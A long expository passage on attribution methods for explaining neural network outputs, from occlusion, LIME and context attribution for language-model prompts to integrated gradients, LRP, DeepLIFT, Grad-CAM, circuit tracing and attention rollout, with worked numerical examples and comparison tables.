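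How much unnatural inputs matter depends on what the explanation is for. The output at (2, 0, 2) shows how the function behaves there, which an engineer looking for faults may want to know. But it is weaker evidence about why the network gave a particular output for a real input. Perturbation-based explanations can also be manipulated, because a model can behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones.

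### Which parts of a prompt produced an answer

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language model prompts, which may contain search results or long documents. The features are usually words, sentences or whole sources, and the target is often the log-probability of an answer the model has already given. Researchers keep this answer fixed, remove parts of the prompt, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.

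Occlusion that removes one part of the input at a time is also called leave-one-out. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with a prompt containing twelve short news items and a question about the colour of a heated ceramic coating. Removing the item about the coating lowered the answer's log-probability the most.

Leave-one-out can miss sources that repeat each other. If two search results state the fact, removing either one may leave the answer as probable as before. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) avoids this by removing many sources at random and fitting a linear model to the results. If it keeps each source with probability one half, about a quarter of the altered prompts contain neither copy of the fact, and the linear model assigns weight to both. *TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as a version of LIME that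 gives every altered prompt the same weight, and found that both performed worse than the best methods at tracing answers to their sources in long prompts.

Relatively few queries can be enough when the features are whole sources. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which concerns conversations between users and AI agents, each use of ContextCite took 64 runs of the model over the conversation, while methods that combine attention weights needed only one. An agent's answer may depend on an earlier message that itself depends on a document, so *Tokengeist* also applies ContextCite repeatedly to trace the answer back one step at a time. Each further step takes another 64 runs.

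These methods are harder to use on commercial models than their query counts suggest. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran ContextCite on a local server because ContextCite needs the model's logits. Log-probabilities would also work, but they must be for the original answer under each altered prompt, and an interface that returns them only for newly generated text will often return them for a different answer. The paper's alternative uses a bandit algorithm, which spends more of its trials on options that have done well so far. The paper compared the methods under equal query limits, which matters because nearly all of them improve with more queries.

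Scoring individual words in a long document is much harder. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. LIME may then have to estimate thousands of coefficients from 1,000 altered copies, and many different sets of coefficients fit such data equally well.

Focus-LIME first uses a smaller language model to narrow down the text. It runs LIME on that model to score the paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into sentences, and repeats the process until only a short passage remains. It then runs LIME on the original model, removing words from that passage and leaving the rest of the document intact.

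Liu and colleagues tested the word scores on yes-or-no questions about contracts, using two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They removed between 1 and 100 of the highest-scoring words and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's answer. With ordinary LIME, the average fall was 0 for both models, so removing the words it selected made no measurable difference. With Focus-LIME, it was 0.481 for GPT-4o and 0.524 for DeepSeek V3. When the original model also did the narrowing, the falls were 0.489 and 0.535, only slightly larger than with the cheaper model.

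Part of this gain may come from more natural inputs. Ordinary LIME removes words throughout the contract, which can make it unreadable, while Focus-LIME alters one passage and keeps the rest readable. Focus-LIME therefore reduces both the number of coefficients and the damage to the text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Words outside the chosen passage get no score, so an error in the narrowing stage can hide an influential clause.

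Explaining only the smaller model and assuming that the larger one works in the same way would take less computation. Liu and colleagues tried this with 10,000 altered copies, and the average fall was again 0. However, ordinary LIME also failed when they ran it directly on the larger models, so this result is weak evidence about whether the small and large models rely on the same words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) addresses the broader question of when an explanation from an open model is valid evidence about how a closed one works, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

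Liaw and colleagues reduce the number of model runs that leave-one-out needs. They give each word a setting from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed) and write the model's output as a Taylor series in these settings. A backward pass gives the first-order terms exactly. For the higher-order terms, which include the effects of larger changes, the algorithm combines derivatives along random directions into an estimate for every word at once.

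They proved that the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or to the number of words, if that is smaller. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, and a constant factor multiplies it. For long prompts, the length therefore drops out. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called stability. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using the same kind of evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor.

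The practical evidence is still slight. Liaw and colleagues ran their experiment on the twelve news items with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The estimated terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, but they note that with only twelve items it may be faster to remove each one in turn. The algorithm also needs gradients and control over the attention layers, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it.

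Even an exact measurement can be hard to interpret, because a language model's output may change after any edit to its prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring how much the output changes after superficial edits that should not affect the answer. Suppose deleting the word "urgent" lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.3. If superficial edits of similar size typically lower it by 0.25, most of the drop is not evidence that the model relied on that word.

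## Model-specific methods: tracing the output back through the network

Someone who has a network's weights, not just query access, can run a forward pass and record the value of every neuron. They can then work backward from the target neuron, calculating at each layer what value to pass to the neurons below.

In the small network at (2, 1, 2), the only difficult step is the ReLU in h1, which is off at the baseline and on at the input. The methods differ mainly in how they handle a unit like this.

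### The gradient

The backward pass for A starts with a derivative of 1 at A. The weights from h1 and h2 to A are 2 and 1, so these are the derivatives of A with respect to h1 and h2. Both ReLUs have positive inputs, so they pass the derivatives back unchanged. The first-layer weights are all 1, so the map is (2, 2, 1).

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this calculation to image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. It also used the maps as a starting point for separating an object from its background, without training a separate model for that task. Ancona and colleagues describe a saliency map as the absolute value of each derivative, so for B, (−1, −1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1).

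A gradient can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A network with a single input, x, can have an output that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x accounts for the whole rise. Researchers call this problem saturation.

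### Gradient × input

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives (2·2, 2·1, 1·2) = (4, 2, 2). In a linear model, these products would be the features' contributions, but here they add up to 8, while A is 4.

The difference comes from the bias. As long as both ReLUs stay on, the network computes

A = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − 4

The −4 is the bias of −2 in h1 multiplied by the weight of 2. It belongs to no feature, so the map leaves it out and isn't complete.

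Leaving out the bias also makes the scores jump at the threshold. At (0.99, 1, 2), unit h1 is off and the map is (0, 0, 2). At (1.01, 1, 2), h1 is on and the map is (2.02, 2, 2), although A has risen only from 2 to 2.02. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same artefact for the function ReLU(x − 10).

Researchers first proposed gradient × input to make maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values.

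### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the derivative over the whole route from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of i = (x_i − x′_i) · (average of ∂S_c/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x)

A point that lies a fraction α of the way from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 2) is (2α, α, 2α). The sum inside h1 is 3α − 2, which is positive once α exceeds 2/3. The derivative of A with respect to x1 is 0 for the first two thirds of the line and 2 for the last third, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by x1's value of 2 gives x1 a score of 4/3. The average for x2 is the same, but its value is 1, so its score is 2/3. The derivative with respect to x3 is 1 along the whole line, and x3's value is 2, so its score is 2.

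The map (4/3, 2/3, 2) adds up to 4. The method is complete for any network made of the usual layers, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise from one end to the other.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points. With 10 evenly spaced points, four lie beyond the threshold, and the scores come to (1.6, 0.8, 2), a total of 4.4. With 20 points the total is 4.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in the output and adding points if the two don't match. This checks the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the baseline was a sensible choice.

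"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline input that scores close to zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. A map that used this photograph as its baseline would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also proves that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. In the small network, x1 and x2 are interchangeable, but their values are 2 and 1, so the condition allows unequal scores. At (1.5, 1.5, 2), x1 and x2 would each get a score of 1. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also meet the condition, so the proof doesn't settle which of the two methods to use.

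Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ more on the function min(x1, x2). At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it a fault to give all the credit to the smaller input, because this hides the relevance of the other. Their objection is fair if readers are likely to take the zero to mean that the network ignores x2. That reading would be wrong, because lowering x2 below 1 would lower the output.

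One of the paper's applications shows how such a map can reveal an unwanted pattern that a network has learned. The network sorted questions by the type of answer they required, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most high scores fell on relevant phrases, such as "how many" for a number. But in one question the name "charles" contributed to the prediction of a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

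### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output's value instead of its derivative. The target neuron receives a "relevance" equal to its own value. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to its sum. Under the epsilon rule, neuron j sends neuron i in the layer below the amount

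x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

Here x_i is the value of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, z_j is the sum of neuron j's weighted inputs plus its bias, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j. The small number ε keeps the result from growing without limit when z_j is close to zero. A neuron's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

With ε small enough to ignore, the calculation for A takes two steps:

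1. A has a relevance of 4. The units h1 and h2 each added 2 to it, so each receives 2.
2. The unit h2 passes its 2 to x3. In h1 the sum is 1, made up of 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −2 from the bias. So x1 receives (2/1)·2 = 4, x2 receives (1/1)·2 = 2, and the bias takes (−2/1)·2 = −4.

The map is (4, 2, 2), the same as gradient × input. Bach and colleagues show that the features together receive 1 − b/z times a neuron's relevance, where b is the bias. For h1 this factor is 1 + 2 = 3, so its relevance of 2 becomes a total of 6 across x1 and x2.

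They suggest returning the bias's share to the inputs if necessary, but this needs another sharing rule. Dividing the −4 equally between x1 and x2 gives (2, 0, 2), while dividing it in proportion to what they added gives (4/3, 2/3, 2), the same map as integrated gradients. Both results are complete, but the first gives x2 no credit, even though removing x2 would lower A by 2.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods, because Bach and colleagues define it by a set of constraints that many rules satisfy. One alternative rule treats positive and negative inputs to a neuron separately. With all the weight on the positive inputs, it gives (4/3, 2/3, 2) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B. The map for B is complete, since it adds up to B's value of 1, but it leaves out the evidence against the class, because x3 actually added 2 to B while x1 and x2 together subtracted 1.

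LRP doesn't need derivatives, so it also works on models with abrupt steps. Bach and colleagues used it on image classifiers that were not neural networks, including one trained to separate polygons from circles. LRP gave positive scores to pixels near polygons and negative scores to those near circles.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT to avoid both saturation and the jump at a threshold. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and explains the difference between the two outputs. Each step in the network has a multiplier, which plays the part of a derivative but covers the whole change from baseline to input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a non-linear function such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets it to

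multiplier = (change in the function's output) / (change in its input)

The sum inside h1 rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3, while the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Multiplying along the route from x1 to A gives 1 · 1/3 · 2 = 2/3. Since x1 changed by 2, its score is 4/3. The same calculation gives x2 a score of 2/3. The ReLU in h2 has a multiplier of 1, so x3 gets 2. The map is (4/3, 2/3, 2), which is complete.

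The bias needs no share because it is present in both runs and cancels. This also removes the jump. At (1.01, 1, 2), x1 and x2 get about 0.01 each. Saturation isn't a problem either. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2 and x gets the full score of 1.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it takes less computation than integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The two methods agree exactly on the small network because it has only one hidden layer. As the inputs move along a straight line, the sum inside each hidden unit changes at a steady rate, so the ReLU's average slope equals the multiplier. In a deeper network, the values that reach the second hidden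 layer may not change steadily, so the maps can differ.

The Rescale rule also gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

### When the methods coincide

The maps for the small network are:

| Method | Map for A | Sum (A = 4) | Map for B | Sum (B = 1) |
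|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 1) | Not a contribution | (−1, −1, 1) | Not a contribution |
| Gradient × input | (4, 2, 2) | 8 | (−2, −1, 2) | −1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | (4, 2, 2) | 8 | (−2, −1, 2) | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | (4/3, 2/3, 2) | 4 | (−2/3, −1/3, 2) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (4/3, 2/3, 2) | 4 | (−2/3, −1/3, 2) | 1 |
| Occlusion | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | (−1, −1, 2) | 0 |
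| Shapley values | (1, 1, 2) | 4 | (−0.5, −0.5, 2) | 1 |

Ancona and colleagues explained the pairs by proving that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are both ordinary backward passes that replace the slope of each non-linear function f with another number. LRP then multiplies the result by the input, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the input's difference from the baseline. In the table below, z is the sum inside the unit at the input and z′ is the sum at the baseline.

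| Method | Slope used for f | Value for h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The slope at z | 1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | 1/3 |

A programmer can therefore compute either method by replacing the gradient of the non-linear functions, which takes a few lines of code. The formulas also show when the methods give the same map:

- If every non-linear function is a ReLU, LRP equals gradient × input. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the ordinary slope. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same result by a different route.
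- If the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, LRP equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros, because every hidden unit is then zero at the baseline.

In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore agree. Integrated gradients agrees with them too, because no unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input. The disagreement in the table comes entirely from the bias of −2 in h1. If we remove it, A becomes 2·3 + 2 = 8 and all four methods give (4, 2, 2), which is now complete.

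Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion's score is also the feature's value times an average slope, taken as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. As x1 rises from 0 to 2 with x2 fixed at 1, h1 is on for half of the way, so the average slope is 1 and the score is 2. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope as all the features move together.

These results depend on the type of network. A sigmoid, another common non-linear function, has the value 0.5 at zero, so f(z)/z becomes very large when z is close to zero. At z = 0.01 this ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, because a few features received nearly all the relevance.

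When a network multiplies two computed values, DeepLIFT can give scores that don't add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), which outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary gradient, the Rescale rule gives x1 and x2 a score of 1 each, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the correct total of 1. Some text networks contain gates that multiply values in this way, and on one of them DeepLIFT's scores differed from those of integrated gradients. On networks without such products, the two methods agreed closely, so DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, was usually a good substitute. Transformers also multiply values in their attention layers, so they need their own backward rules.

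### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP because the maps can depend on how a network computes its output. Their example consists of two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

g(x1, x2) = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The first network subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU, and the second subtracts it before. The inner results differ only when x1 is below 1, and both networks then output 0, so they give the same output for every input.

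Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to (3, 1), each network outputs 0 for the first half and has a gradient of (1, −1) for the second half. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

DeepLIFT's scores depend on the intermediate values. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, and the map is (1.5, −0.5). In g, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The input to the ReLU around x1 − 1 rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The map is therefore (3 · 2/3, −1) = (2, −1).

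| Method | Map for f | Map for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias included in the sum | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out of the sum | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different maps, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats that LRP lacks implementation invariance. Both claims are true of the version that divides each neuron's relevance without counting the bias. The version above counts the bias and equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so it gives the same map for f and g. But it loses completeness, since its scores add up to 2 and the output is 1.

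The argument for invariance is that training might produce either network by chance, so the difference between them is not a fact about the features. DeepLIFT's scores may reflect a real difference, since g applies its threshold to x1 alone and f applies it to the two features together, but two scores describe that difference poorly. A reader who saw (2, −1) couldn't work out where the threshold was, and might wrongly conclude that x2 matters more in g than in f. The invariant map seems better for deciding which features produced the output.

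### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass to get cleaner pictures. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block it wherever the signal coming back is negative, so it reaches the network's input only along paths where it is positive at every ReLU. They note that the result isn't a true gradient.

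For A, both backward signals are positive, so the map is (2, 2, 1), the same as the gradient. For B, the signal reaching h1 is −1, so the rule blocks it. The map becomes (0, 0, 1), and x1 and x2 seem to have no effect on B. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in the network f above, x2 gets a score of zero for every input, although raising x2 lowers the output whenever the network is on.

On photographs, guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, while gradients look more like noise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the crispness comes largely from the photograph. They analysed an untrained convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights. If the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

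To see why, suppose a two-pixel patch has the values (1, −1), and the network has 100 copies of each of four filters, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A filter responds only if its weighted sum with the patch is positive, so only the copies of (1, 0) and (0, −1) respond. The forward pass has already selected the filters that resemble the patch, and adding them in equal amounts gives a multiple of the patch.

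The gradient multiplies each filter by its weight on the chosen class, so it adds the filters in unequal amounts. If these weights are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. Each kind of filter ends up with a random total, typically within about 10 of zero, and the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. The remaining weights add up to about 40 for each kind, give or take 6, so the result is close to (40, −40). Another class has different random weights but nearly the same totals, so its map is nearly the same.

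Small filters matter here because a few hundred of them can cover most of the directions in a small patch. Nie and colleagues found that a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a better picture than a random network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image.

Trained weights aren't random, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, the convolutional layers filter out some parts of the image, such as patches without edges, and guided backpropagation recovers the rest. But this filtering is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the gradient maps differed far more than the guided ones. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly,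 while the guided map stayed almost the same.

A guided map can therefore show which edges and textures get through the convolutional layers, but it is weak evidence about why the network chose one label over another. Its clean outlines are likely to mislead, because an outline of the panda looks like a good explanation for the label "panda".

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. Each channel's feature map records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel k a weight for the target class c, equal to the average gradient over all of its positions:

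α_k = average over positions of ∂S_c/∂F_k

They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero:

map = ReLU(α_1·F_1 + α_2·F_2 + …)

Suppose the last layer has two channels of 2 by 2 positions and the target is "dog". Channel 1 responds to floppy ears and channel 2 to whiskers. The gradients of the "dog" logit are 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four positions of channel 1, an average of 1. For channel 2 they are 0, −1, −1 and −2, an average of −1. The method therefore subtracts channel 2 from channel 1:

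| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The final map has three zeros with different causes. At the top right, evidence for and against "dog" cancels. At the bottom left, neither channel responds. At the bottom right, the whiskers count against "dog", but the final ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class, and they found that maps without it were worse at locating objects. They also propose reversing the sign of the gradients, which here would give a map with 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Anyone explaining a doubtful label should probably look at both maps.

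The averaging discards information too. If the four gradients for channel 1 were 0, 4, 0 and 0, their average would still be 1, so the map would be the same. The top left would still be brightest, although small changes there would have no effect on the logit. This can't happen in the networks that CAM requires, because their averaging layer makes the gradient the same at every position.

The map is coarse because convolutional networks shrink their grids as they go deeper. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each position in the example would cover a block of 112 by 112 pixels. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made from them were much worse at separating one class from another. Early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

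A coarse map can still reveal a serious fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It was 82% accurate on a more balanced test set, but the Grad-CAM maps were brightest on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 90%, which supports that explanation.

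In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, so a bright region on the cat doesn't mean that the network assigned the label any appreciable probability.

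Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map. In a test, 43 people tried to tell which of two kinds of object in a photograph a map was for. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing, and 61% of the time with the combination. Grad-CAM supplies the information about the class, but the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. Stripes in a map for "tiger cat" may therefore be there only because the cat in the photograph has stripes.

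### Attribution to hidden units

The same calculations can also score hidden units. In the small network, h1 has the value 1 and a weight of 2 on A, so it contributes 2, and h2 also contributes 2. One layer down, x1 adds 2 to the sum inside h1, x2 adds 1 and the bias adds −2. Keeping the two steps separate shows that x1 and x2 act through one unit with a threshold.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply this idea to language models in what they call attribution graphs. A large model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a substitute for some of its layers, with hidden units that are easier to interpret. The graph connects words in the prompt, these units and the logits of possible next words. Each connection has the weight

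(value of the source unit) · (derivative of the target unit's sum with respect to the source)

The method computes the derivative while holding the attention weights and other non-linear steps fixed. This makes the connections linear, and the values of those entering a unit add up to its total input. For a prompt asking for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph ran from the last three words, through units for their first letters, to the output "DAG".

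The substitute's most likely next word matched that of an 18-layer model on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections for each prompt they study, so that the outputs match exactly. The substitute could still produce the same output through a different mechanism, so they also changed the values of individual units and checked the effects in the original model. These effects mostly agreed with the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

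## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer's attention weights look like an explanation, and they are easy to extract and display as an image. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether such an image explains the model's output.

### Self-attention

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each word piece or image patch. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Lopardo and colleagues write the weight that a position with query q places on position t as

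α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / (sum over u of exp(q·k_u / √d))

Here k_t is the key at position t, and d is the number of entries in each key. This is the softmax function again, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then uses them to average the values:

output = α_1·v_1 + α_2·v_2 + … + α_T·v_T

"Self-attention" means that the queries, keys and values all come from the same input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write the calculation for all positions at once:

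A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

O = A·V

Row i of the matrix A contains the weights that position i uses.

Each layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different trained matrices. The layer adds their combined result to the vector already at the position, a step called the residual connection. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 144 matrices of attention weights for a single input.

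Suppose a classifier with one layer and one head reads the two-word review "Film drags". It takes its answer from an extra classification position, as many transformers do. The scaled products of query and key are 1.39 for "film" and 0 for "drags". Their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

### Why the weights are not yet contributions

By weight alone, "film" seems to matter four times as much as "drags", but a word's contribution also depends on its value. Suppose that, at full weight, the value for "film" would add 0.5 to the "positive" logit and the value for "drags" would subtract 3. The contributions are then 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 · (−3) = −0.6, and the logit is −0.2. "Drags" has the larger contribution despite its smaller weight, and the opposite sign. Lopardo and colleagues point out that if the final layer cancels a word's value completely,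 the word has no influence through that value, however large its weight.

Attention weights also aren't specific to a target neuron. If every effect on the "negative" logit is the opposite of the effect on the "positive" logit, the contributions to "negative" are −0.4 and 0.6, but the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for both logits.

Explaining a larger model also requires combining attention weights from many heads and layers. Lopardo and colleagues show that averaging the weights across heads can give a very different explanation from taking the largest weight from any head. Combining layers is harder, because after the first layer the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words.

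In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how closely attention weights match each word's effect on the output of a small six-layer transformer. The model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, then compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

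### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It first averages the weights over the heads in each layer. To account for the residual connection, it then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

A′ = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

Finally, it multiplies these matrices together across the layers.

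Suppose an input has two positions, and both layers of a model have the weights [[0.8, 0.2], [0.5, 0.5]]. Averaging with the identity gives [[0.9, 0.1], [0.25, 0.75]] for each layer, and multiplying the two matrices gives

[[0.835, 0.165], [0.4125, 0.5875]]

The entry 0.835 adds the weights of two routes from the first input to the first position in the last layer. The route that stays at the first position has weight 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and the route through the second position has weight 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) expands rollout path by path in the same way.

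If the classifier reads its answer from the first position, the rollout scores are 0.835 and 0.165. These scores are the same for every output because the calculation doesn't use the outputs.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow from a position in the last layer to each input. In the example, 0.9 can reach the first input directly and 0.1 through the second position, a total of 1. Each route can carry only 0.1 to the second input, a total of 0.2. The scores (1, 0.2) don't add to 1 because attention flow calculates each one separately. Chefer and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it was too slow.

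In the verb model, the last-layer correlation with the placeholder test rose from 0.29 for the raw weights to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The result was much weaker for DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews. Its correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout seems to correct for the mixing of positions, but this mixing was evidently not the only reason the weights were a poor guide.

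*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that the rollout calculation omits the value and output matrices, the normalization layers and the feed-forward networks. The equal average with the identity matrix is also a guess. If the attention layer adds only a small vector to a large one, the true exchange between positions is much smaller than the half implied by that average.

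Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is also biased toward the start of the input in language models that generate text, because each position in them can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose the second position divides its weight equally between itself and the first in every layer. After averaging with the identity, its weight on itself is 0.75 per layer. Over 12 layers this falls to 0.75¹², or about 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first word piece, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each position can attend to.

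### Gradient-weighted relevance

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the weights with quantities that depend on the target class. For each layer b they compute

Ā_b = I + average over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

Here ∇A_b contains the derivatives of the target output with respect to the attention weights, R_b contains the relevance that a version of LRP assigns to those weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. The method multiplies the Ā_b matrices across the layers and takes the row for the classification position.

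Unlike the attention weights alone, the derivatives depend on the target neuron and the values, and they can be positive or negative. In "Film drags", the derivative of the "positive" logit is 0.5 with respect to the weight on "film" and −3 with respect to the weight on "drags". If we use the attention weights in place of R_b, the products are 0.4 and −0.6, the same contributions as before. Setting negative products to zero gives the map (0.4, 0) for "positive" and (0, 0.6) for "negative". The two maps now differ, but each omits the evidence against its class.

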